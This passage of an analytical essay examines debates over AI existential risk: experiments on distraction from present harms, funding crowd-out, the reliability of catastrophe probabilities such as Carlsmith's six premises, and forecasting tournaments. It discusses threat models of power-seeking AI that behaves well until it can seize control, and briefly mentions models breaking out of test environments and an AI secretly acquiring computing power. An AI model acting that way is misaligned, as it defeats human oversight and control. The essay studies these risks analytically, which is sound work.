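The psychological version of the claim is easier to test, and Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, have tested it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments from the first half of 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses before collecting the data.

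They divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short lead texts. One group read about AI's existential risks, another about its immediate risks and the third about its benefits. The control group read no headlines. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

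Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1 they rated AI's *capability*, meaning how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this might mix up two things, so in Study 2 they asked separately about *likelihood*, the chance of an outcome within ten years, and *impact*, how significant it would be if it happened. Study 3 included all three ratings. These are the main effects of reading the extinction headlines:

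| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
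| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Researchers conventionally take a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so many that a few results will look convincing by chance. The adjusted p-values correct for this.

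The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. If the distraction claim were right about readers, their ratings of immediate risks should have fallen too, but most rose slightly or hardly changed. The exception was perceived impact in Study 2, which fell by 0.42 points, a change that was not quite statistically significant after adjustment. People still expected the harm but thought it mattered less, as the BMJ ethicists would predict.

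Study 3 did not reproduce the fall. Its result deserves more weight because it had more participants and they rated every statement, whereas those in Study 2 rated one chosen at random from each category. Based on the published p-value, the true effect in Study 3 probably lies between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, a range that excludes a fall as large as the one in Study 2. The two estimates differ by more than would usually happen by chance. Half the participants in Study 2 were British and none in Study 3 were, so British readers may have reacted differently. Repeating Study 3 in Britain would help to settle this.

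Participants in every group thought AI was both more likely and more able to cause immediate harm than existential catastrophe. This is some evidence that the public had not forgotten about bias and job losses in 2024. But participants read only five headlines, once, which is much less exposure than the weeks of coverage that followed Coxon's resignation.

The comparison with a control group that read nothing also leaves out an important way news could distract people. A newspaper may drop a story about wrongful arrests to make room for one about extinction. Measuring what readers lose in that case would require comparing the group that read about extinction with the group that read about immediate risks.

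### Money, laws and research

A survey of individuals can't show whether institutions neglect present harms. Participants can rate every risk nine out of ten, but a foundation that spends its last million dollars on alignment can't also spend it helping people whom an algorithm has wrongly denied benefits. A few hundred funders, committee chairs and laboratory heads make most of these decisions, and they could increase or cut spending on present harms regardless of how worried the public is.

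In *AI going rogue?*, a review of the academic literature on existential risk from AI, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that the idea is already shaping policy. They note that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning to the European Parliament in 2023, and that Bengio became chair of a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI a year later. This is good evidence that worried people have influence, but Bareis and colleagues don't identify any measure against present harms that officials dropped as a result. Some of their American evidence is weaker. They say Vice President JD Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped bring existential risk to the centre of US policy, but Andreessen has publicly dismissed the idea that AI will kill everyone.

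Both sides cite SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 extinction statement, helped to draft it. Bareis and colleagues take the bill as evidence that fear of catastrophe has reached lawmakers, while Swoboda and colleagues take the veto as evidence that politicians resist it. The bill took up legislators' time even though it failed, so it could still have displaced some work on present harms. But Newsom signed the deepfake bills, so SB 1047 clearly didn't stop all such work. It is also a poor example of extinction talk serving companies, since it would have required safety tests and made developers legally liable, and Newsom worried that it would burden them.

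In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) asserts that scholars of existential risk prefer to study speculative dangers from AI over well-documented calamities, and that institutes close to the industry help to spread such speculation. A literature search by Bareis and colleagues suggests that the academic field is small. In September 2024 they looked in two large databases of scholarly work for papers on existential risk from AI or uncontrollable AI, and found 188 after removing duplicates, of which 81 met their criteria for review. Such a small field seems unlikely to be crowding out research on bias or surveillance. However, much writing on existential risk appears in blogs, books and company reports, which such a search misses, and a count of papers doesn't show where talented researchers or large grants go.

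Measuring crowding out requires an estimate of what would have happened without the concern about extinction. Suppose a foundation spends $100 million a year on AI, including $40 million for work on present harms. After extinction risk gets wide publicity, the budget grows to $150 million, and work on present harms gets $50 million. Funding for that work has risen by a quarter, but its share of the budget has dropped from 40% to a third. Neither change shows whether the publicity helped or hurt. If the budget would have stayed at $100 million without the publicity, with the same split, the publicity added $10 million to work on present harms. If the budget would have grown to $150 million anyway, with the original split, the publicity reduced funding for that work by $10 million. Grunewald's finding that funding for AI ethics did not fall is compatible with both possibilities.

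The same question arises about where new money for AI safety comes from. A donor convinced by the expected-value argument might otherwise have paid for malaria nets, in which case the people who lose out are not victims of AI. To find out, researchers would need to ask funders what they would have funded instead, or compare how their grants changed after they took an interest in existential risk with how grants changed at similar funders who never did.

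Recent swings in public alarm offer another way to test whether concern about extinction crowds out present harms. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) observed in March that people had largely dropped the subject since 2023. Six months later Coxon resigned, and the subject was widely discussed again. If concern about extinction crowds out present harms, news coverage, parliamentary hearings, enforcement cases and grants concerned with those harms should have grown faster during the lull and more slowly after September 2026. Their growth should have sped up after September if concern about one risk spreads to others. Ball's list of present dangers, for instance, appeared in an article responding to Coxon and Hubinger.

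Elections, scandals and new AI models also affect what institutions do, so a simple before-and-after count could mislead. But the timing of Coxon's resignation probably had little to do with the timetable of any bill on deepfakes or biased hiring. Researchers could therefore compare the progress of such bills in countries where his warning dominated the news and countries where it got little coverage. If bills slowed down only where the warning got the most coverage, that would be much better evidence for the distraction claim than its defenders have offered so far.

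## Can anyone justify a probability of AI catastrophe?

Shendruk described the published odds of extinction as hunches with a percent sign. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, had made a more careful version of this objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology in 2024. They accept that a unique event can have a probability, but deny that anyone has given good grounds for a particular figure for extinction from AI. They conclude that governments shouldn't act on the existing figures. A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by appealing to past cases, a theory or personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail here.

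### Past cases and theories

Most estimates of risk come from past cases. An insurer estimates how likely a driver is to crash from the records of similar drivers. Those drivers are the *reference class*, the set of past cases used to estimate the probability of a new one. No reference class is uniquely correct. The insurer could use drivers from the same city or drivers of the same age, and the two estimates might differ by 20%, which is close enough to set a price. The choice is harder for political events. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, notes that when Greece seemed about to leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever left it. One could still compare a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions.

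People have tried to estimate the probability of extinction from AI using reference classes such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it, which is mainly what a forecaster needs to know. The choice of reference class also nearly determines the estimate, because no earlier invention has killed everyone, but the arrival of a more capable species has led to many extinctions.

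A good theory can justify a probability without past cases. We can know that a fair die has a one in six chance of landing on six without throwing it, because the die is symmetrical. Some researchers have tried to reason about AI in a similar way, by assuming that a machine as capable as a person would need about as many computations as a human brain. That assumption is shaky, and even if it is right, it only helps predict when such a machine might arrive, not whether people could control it.

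Both methods work for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how quickly impacts become rarer as their energy increases, so they can extrapolate to impacts larger than any they have seen. Researchers can also use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to work out which impacts would be catastrophic, by calculating how much energy would throw up enough dust to darken the sky for a long time and ruin harvests worldwide.

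Even plentiful data are much less useful without a theory. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal discusses a catalogue of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which attacks become rarer at a fairly regular rate as the death toll rises. Extending that trend to the whole human race gives a three-in-a-billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this number seriously, because the trend holds over three orders of magnitude in the data and the calculation extends it over seven more. If the trend curved down very slightly, the chance could be a thousand times smaller. The slope also changed a good deal during those 50 years, and new weapons could change it again.

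An asteroid's path also doesn't depend on what people do unless they try to deflect it, so astronomers can estimate the chance of an impact if nobody intervenes and then ask how much a deflection system would help. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that AI has no such baseline. Without human activity there would be no AI, and companies already try to make their systems controllable because customers want products that follow instructions. An estimate of 10% might therefore be the risk if safety work stops, if it continues at today's rate, or if governments react as strongly as the forecaster expects. People who agree about the technology could give very different numbers because they have different policies in mind.

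### Judgement without a track record

Narayanan and Kapoor call subjective probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point out that estimates of extinction risk from AI differ by orders of magnitude, even among forecasters who spent months trying to persuade one another.

titotal gives several reasons for this spread. Someone who has to guess the population of Tanzania can at least be sure that it is more than ten thousand and less than a billion or so, but the probability of extinction has no such limits. People also cling to the first number they encounter. The same kind of respondents give far lower answers when a survey asks them to fill in "1 in X" and mentions deaths by lightning than when it asks for a percentage. And if a well-known thinker says 5%, others may settle near 5% because so many clever people already have.

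A forecaster who can't explain an estimate might still earn trust by having been right before. Forecasting competitions measure accuracy with scoring rules. Under the *logarithmic score*, a forecaster receives the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. Someone who gave rain an 80% chance scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if it rains and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it stays dry, and the best possible score is 0. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The same forecast scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower is better. Under either rule, forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe.

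Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither score would expose someone who exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions about events whose real probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the real probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, so G gives 1% to an event with a one-in-a-million chance.

G's mistake makes very little difference to the average score. Suppose an event has a real chance of one in a thousand, and F gives it 0.1% while G gives it 1%. If the event doesn't happen, F beats G by 0.009 on the logarithmic score. If it does, G beats F by 2.3. On average, F is ahead by about 0.007 on the logarithmic score and by only 0.00008 on the Brier score.

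Their estimate of how many forecasts it would take to expose G works as follows, with ε standing for G's minimum of 1%:

1. The minimum matters only for events with a real probability below ε, which are a fraction ε of all the questions.
2. On those questions F's average lead is of the order of ε on the logarithmic score and ε² on the Brier score.
3. Over all questions the lead is therefore of the order of ε² = 10⁻⁴ or ε³ = 10⁻⁶.
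4. Luck also affects the scores. The variance is about 0.1 per forecast, so an average over *N* forecasts has a standard deviation of √(0.1/*N*).
5. For luck to be smaller than F's lead, *N* has to be of the order of 1 divided by the square of that lead.

This gives 1/ε⁴, or 10⁸ forecasts, for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶, or 10¹², for the Brier score. Nobody will ever make that many forecasts, and Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that this kind of exaggeration can't be detected.

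That conclusion is too strong, because the numbers are enormous only when F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, they would get identical scores on every event with a real chance of 1% or more, and luck would mostly affect both alike. F would then have a 95% chance of outscoring G after roughly 100,000 questions, of which only about 1,000 would concern events with a chance below 1%. An organiser could ask just those 1,000 questions, which would be a lot of work but possible.

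However, a thousand good forecasts about rare storms, bankruptcies and coups would be poor evidence that someone can judge the chance of extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point with the example of a forecaster who has an excellent record on elections and announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. So the lack of a reference class makes it hard to judge both the risk and the forecasters.

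Some researchers reward forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts, so they can score them without waiting for the outcome. In tests on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, this worked as well as ordinary scoring. The method assumes that forecasters who work harder will get closer to the truth, and so to one another. But when there is little evidence to find, they can also agree by copying the last published median.

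Narayanan and Kapoor also think that the logarithmic score encourages inflated estimates. Anyone who gives an event a probability of zero receives an infinite penalty if it happens, so they argue that an unsure forecaster will rationally report the high end of their range. In a note they put it more accurately: such a forecaster should report the *mean* of the range, when the median may be closer to what people understand by a belief. The difference can be huge. Someone who is 90% confident that the risk is one in a million, and 10% confident that it is 10%, has a median of one in a million but a mean of

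0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.01,

or 1%. For an expected-value calculation, the mean is the right number to use. But a reader who sees "1%" could easily miss that this person thinks the danger is most likely negligible.

### Multiplying six premises

A forecaster can make a judgement easier to check by dividing it into steps. The best-known example for AI is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He divides the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

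| Premise | Carlsmith's figure | Running product | Running product with 90% for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI that is very capable and plans towards goals | 65% | 65% | 90% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% | 81% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 73% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 14% | 66% |
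| This grows until humanity permanently loses nearly all its power | 40% | 5.4% | 59% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 53% |

Carlsmith rounded his answer to 5%, then raised it to more than 10% in 2022. The last column shows that someone who is 90% sure of every premise ends up with 53%, about ten times Carlsmith's original figure, even though no single step would look extreme to someone who shared his general outlook.

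Moderate errors compound in the same way. If each of six estimates is too high by a quarter, their product is too high by a factor of 1.25⁶, or nearly four. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, describe a much larger discrepancy in a dispute over experiments that make influenza viruses more dangerous. Two sets of researchers estimated the chance of such work causing a pandemic, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. Both used the same simple model, in which someone in a laboratory becomes infected and the safety measures then fail.

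Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps can also make an outcome look too unlikely. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%. Trump won the nomination, and titotal explains that Silver's mistake was probably to treat the stages as independent, when a candidate who got through the early ones was more likely to get through the rest.

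The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that three further steps towards catastrophe each have a 90% chance if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. If we don't know which it is, each step on its own has a probability of 50%, and multiplying these gives 12.5%. But the correct probability of all three is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, which is 36.5%. Carlsmith's method allows for this, since each of his figures assumes that the earlier premises are true, but it is easy to forget to raise the later figures enough.

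The estimate also depends on how the problem is divided. Carlsmith lists everything that must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, so each extra step lowers the estimated risk. A pessimist could instead list six things that must all go right for humanity to survive. If each has a 90% chance, the chance of survival is 53% and the chance of catastrophe is 47%. Both lists can be accurate, but someone who considers only one will probably miss something. Carlsmith's total also leaves out other routes to catastrophe, such as people deliberately using AI to make a biological weapon.

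Still, the steps are useful because they show what people disagree about. AI has advanced a lot since 2021, and anyone who now considers Carlsmith's first premise certain can replace 65% with 100% and get 7.9% overall. Someone who thinks companies will solve alignment in order to sell their products can lower the probability of the third premise. Nobody could correct a 5% estimate this way if it came without the steps. But the steps don't supply the missing evidence, so each of the six figures remains a judgement.

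### When rival theories predict the same history

According to a more technical objection from 2026, even an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power and perfect logic, who used all the evidence correctly, could not reach a *canonical* probability of AI catastrophe. A canonical probability is one that all reasonable scientific approaches would roughly agree on, given the evidence.

The argument uses Bayes' rule, which tells people how to revise a probability when evidence arrives:

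new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one theory is true, divided by its probability if a rival theory is true. Suppose that on one theory, advanced AI behaves well until it is strong enough to seize control, and on a rival theory, companies and governments keep it in check. Someone who thinks the first theory is 10% likely has prior odds of 1:9. Then AI becomes more useful over the next year, and nobody loses control of it. If such a year is 70% likely on either theory, the likelihood ratio is 0.7 ÷ 0.7 = 1, and the odds are still 1:9. After ten such years, this person would still be at 10% and someone who began at 90% would still be at 90%, so the evidence would have brought them no closer to agreement.

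Evidence changes the probability much more when it is more likely on one theory than on the other. If an observation is three times as likely on the first theory, the odds go from 1:9 to 3:9, and the probability from 10% to 25%. After ten independent observations like that, the odds are 6,561:1. The person who began at 9:1 would be even more confident, but both would be above 99.9%, so their starting points would hardly matter. This happens with asteroids because every new observation of an orbit bears on the chance of a collision.

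The objection adds that the same evidence about AI can move people in opposite directions. When a new model finds many unknown security flaws, a pessimist sees a machine learning to break into things, while an optimist sees that defenders can now fix the flaws before criminals find them. If this keeps happening, the gap between their views shrinks and grows more or less at random, and may close far too slowly to help policymakers.

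One reply is that ordinary facts are much more informative than this. If intelligent aliens whose planet had never had an impact saw an object the size of the Moon heading towards them, they could still predict the result from physics and geology. In the same way, the reply goes, what people already know about algorithms, economics and politics bears on whether AI will end in catastrophe. People on both sides appeal to such facts all the time, and on this view a patient enough reasoner could work out who is right.

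The argument's author answers that the aliens face an unprecedented event but already understand how it works. With AI, people disagree about which processes are at work, and more computing power can't create evidence that would tell the theories apart. The author accepts that people argue from everyday facts, but thinks the two sides draw opposite conclusions from these facts because they start from different pictures of how the world works.

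The mathematics is correct, but it applies only if the theories predict the same history, which is a question of fact. Their predictions probably differ somewhat. For example, someone might have said that the models' break-outs from test environments in the summer of 2026 had a 60% chance on the pessimistic theory and a 20% chance on the optimistic one. That ratio of three would raise a person's probability for the pessimistic theory from 10% to 25%. An optimist could reply with Mitchell's point about OpenAI's carelessness. If carelessness explains the break-in at Hugging Face, both theories could have predicted it equally well, and the ratio would be close to one.

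The author suggests that the two sides agree, before a test takes place, on what they would learn from each result. This would help here because neither side could reinterpret the result afterwards. They might agree, for instance, that an AI system secretly acquiring large amounts of computing power would be a step towards catastrophe, and that seeing it should raise everyone's estimate.

The objection also concerns the definition of existential catastrophe. "Permanent loss of humanity's potential" means that humanity never recovers, which nobody can confirm by watching for a limited time, since recovery might begin the following year. A computer that simulates possible futures and counts the catastrophes has to stop each simulation somewhere, so it will misclassify some of them. Two forecasters who use different cut-offs are estimating the probability of different events. This is a problem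 for Bostrom's broad definition but hardly one for extinction, which is easy to identify.

### The case for using numbers anyway

In Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Alexander again defends giving probabilities for unique events. He is answering people who think a probability should describe something like an urn with 400 white balls and 600 black ones. On their view, nobody can give a probability that people will land on Mars before 2050 or that AI will destroy humanity this century.

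Alexander maintains that a probability doesn't show how much its author knows, and doesn't have to. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and we know almost everything relevant about it. If two teams I have never heard of play each other, I should also give each a 50% chance, because I know nothing about them. Both numbers are right, but I would revise the second as soon as I learned that one team's goalkeeper was injured. Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander about unique events, but they worry that policymakers will treat a number like the one for the match as though it rested on as much knowledge as the one for the coin. Alexander's defence doesn't remove that danger.

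Other defenders of forecasting emphasise that people who avoid numbers usually use vague language instead. Twenty-three NATO officers interpreted the same expressions of probability in widely different ways. A politician who calls the risk from AI "negligible" is also making a forecast, but nobody can check it or compare it with an estimate of 1%.

Putting numbers on beliefs can also expose inconsistencies that words like "remote" might hide. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, and sees a 1% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will black out the United States for a day. The sceptic also says that such a blackout would raise the risk of catastrophe to one in a thousand. These beliefs can't all be right, because a 1% chance of a blackout followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe already makes one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's original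 estimate. Someone who would be that alarmed by a blackout should either be more worried now or think a blackout less likely.

Changes in a forecast are also informative. On 15 December 2021, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Their forecast rose to 45% by 28 January and to 70% overnight on 11 February, while some commentators were still writing that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. But invasions have many precedents, satellite images showed troops gathering, and forecasters learned the outcome within weeks. The example shows that people can forecast a particular event without the known odds of an urn, but not that they can do so without precedents and quick feedback.

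Beard and colleagues share much of the critics' dissatisfaction with these estimates but think researchers should keep making them, because society has to compare risks to decide which to work on, especially when reducing one increases another. They reviewed 67 published estimates of existential and similar risks and found that researchers often repeat badly made ones when better ones exist. They recommend wider use of methods such as the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates anonymously, see one another's reasons and then revise. They add that when evidence is scarce, the starting estimate has an unusually large influence on the result, so it is worth choosing carefully.

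In his book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord claims less for his estimates. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes him asking readers not to consider them precise, because their purpose "is to show the right order of magnitude". That is a sensible way to read such numbers, but forecasters disagree even about the order of magnitude.

### Who decides what gets a probability?

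Schuster, who wrote *Calamity Theory* with Woods, objects to how researchers choose which disasters to estimate. He summarises the book's criticism in *Anti-Apocalyptic Methods for Apocalypse Studies*, published by CAPAS, a research centre at Heidelberg University. He thinks Bostrom built the field on a few narrow principles, including "probabilistic scenario planning", and that this favours spectacular disasters with technological solutions. Bostrom counts genocides as catastrophes but not as existential risks, which Schuster finds callous towards people whose lives and ways of life are already threatened by racist and colonial policies. He wants researchers to rely more on consultation, consent, dialogue and critique, and on cooperation between the humanities and the sciences.

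This is partly an objection to Bostrom's values and partly a point about method that forecasters should take seriously. Nobody can give a probability to a disaster that nobody has thought of. If a small group of similar people draws up the list of scenarios, it will have gaps that skill with probabilities can't fill. A gradual loss of control, spread over decades and many institutions, is also harder to turn into a forecasting question than a pandemic that begins in a particular year.

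Consulting more people could fill some of these gaps, though it wouldn't produce past cases of superintelligence or a theory of how to control it. Leaving a scenario off the list makes the estimated total too low, so this objection is no reason for complacency. Schuster himself says Bostrom was right that the risks on his list need urgent study.

### What would show that the risk is low?

A low estimate is as doubtful as a high one, because there is no reference class or theory to support either, forecasters are hard to check, and the likelihood ratio is nearly useless. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this up to a point, writing that even the lower published figures may be far too high but that "we just can't know for sure". Yet they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A commenter asked how they could be confident of that if forecasts are so unreliable.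 They could reply that one can know a measure increases a risk without knowing how large the risk was, just as a doctor can know that smoking harms a patient without knowing the patient's life expectancy. But they would then need a good account of what causes the risk.

Their argument about bias does give a reason to think the published estimates are too high. People often go into AI research because they believe AI can change the world, and those who believe this can reasonably think it might change the world for the worse. Among people who work on AI safety, a high estimate can be a sign of commitment. Many forecasters also belong to the effective altruism movement, or are familiar with it, and its members have long worried about AI. No results come in to reveal and correct a bias about extinction, as they soon would for a bias about elections.

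It is unclear how far to lower the estimates to correct for bias. If bias has inflated a 10% estimate tenfold, the risk is 1%, which Jones found high enough to justify large public spending if it would reduce the danger. Bias can also make estimates too low. titotal mentions that people tend to expect the future to resemble the present, and that some avoid information that might make them feel doomed. Narayanan and Kapoor leave underestimates aside because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. That may be a fair rule for politics, but it doesn't affect the size of the risk.

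Ignorance doesn't justify a middling number either. titotal imagines a friend, Ed, who knows nothing about volcanoes and is asked how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, which is about 700 times lower. Anyone who gives AI catastrophe 5% merely to avoid seeming overconfident makes the same mistake.

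A low estimate can be well founded if someone shows why the disaster would be hard to bring about. titotal does this for the possibility that terrorists could use asteroid-deflection technology to steer an asteroid into the Earth. Hardly anyone wants to kill billions of people, the mission would need dozens or hundreds of people to cooperate, and hitting a planet is much harder than missing one. These facts justify putting the chance below one in 10,000, even though there are no past cases to count.

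Marcus attempts something similar for AI when he asks how a machine could kill everyone. Someone could do the same for a permanent loss of control. If they showed that people would almost always recover from a misaligned system's attempt to take power, it might be right to cut the probability of Carlsmith's fifth premise from 40% to 1%, and his total would fall from 5.1% to about 0.13%. Pointing out that the 40% was a guess gives no reason to replace it with 1% or 80%.

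## What forecasts and events show

Nobody can yet check a forecast of human extinction, but forecasters have also made smaller predictions about AI, and the dates for some of these have passed. Researchers have compared those predictions with what happened, brought together people who disagree to debate, and surveyed thousands of experts about their concerns.

### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. 89 were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and 80 were *superforecasters*, generalists with an excellent record of predicting events up to two years ahead. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, explained their reasoning and debated their forecasts in teams. The organisers paid bonuses for persuasive reasoning and scored the long-range forecasts by how well each person predicted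 the other participants' answers.

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance, and the median superforecaster a 0.38% chance, that AI would cause human extinction or cut the world's population below 5,000 by 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

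The participants' continued disagreement is odd if people revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, because hearing good reasons from informed opponents should usually bring them closer together. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants were looking for support for what they already believed, which is easier when nobody will prove them wrong for decades. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. The difference between their near and distant forecasts has a more innocent explanation, since someone who thinks that only a superintelligence could kill everyone has no reason to expect anything extreme before one exists.

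The experts were not a random sample of their professions. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, versus 9% of the superforecasters. Roughly half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and one reader of the announcement suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. The briefing material may also have influenced the answers, because four of the seven earlier estimates of AI risk it listed were 5%.

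In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace human labour. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, still six times as high as the superforecasters'. Only about two dozen experts answered, and the question with this assumption didn't specify that AI had to be the cause.

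The organisers also asked how people would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to avoid existential risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share. A superforecaster could evidently put the chance of extinction from AI below one in 200 and still think that reducing it was the best use of extra money in that field. But participants were choosing only among existential risks, so their answers don't show whether they would have put AI safety ahead of malaria nets or help for victims of fraud.

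### How the short-run forecasts turned out

Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had known outcomes when the institute checked them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four concerned what AI would be able to do. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

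| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a set of exam questions | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. If the four questions were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. But rapid improvement in language models probably explains all four results, so the evidence is much weaker than that.

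The check gives little reason to put more trust in the experts' 3% for extinction as well. When the institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risk, every correlation was close to zero, so accurate forecasters were about as worried as inaccurate ones. The accuracy scores also covered subjects such as green hydrogen, where both groups were too optimistic, and accuracy on AI alone might be more relevant. Even then, a good record of forecasting exam scores may not carry over to an event without precedent.

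Participants who were best at predicting one another's answers gave lower estimates of extinction risk. But they were predicting opinions rather than events, and the superforecasters did better mainly because they knew what other superforecasters would say. On the questions with real outcomes, individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

Forecasters have since raised their expectations. The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI every month. The spring 2026 survey used the *time horizon*, a measure from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest time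 horizon at 80% success was an hour and a half. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Superforecasters are no longer the more sceptical group on this measure. Their median date for eight-hour tasks was 2028, two years before the experts'.

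### Why argument changes so few minds

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in April and May 2023 that brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven were experts concerned about the risk. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and others in effective altruism had recommended the concerned experts, so the participants were not a representative sample of opinion. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

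The concerned and sceptical groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined this as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, so the concerned group's median was still more than 160 times as high. The sceptics had little influence on even this small fall. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

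Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Disagreement about whether powerful AI is coming doesn't explain it either. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would surpass human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad, and the sceptics gave a similar 30%. The sceptics also started from the idea that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large animals that died out when humans arrived.

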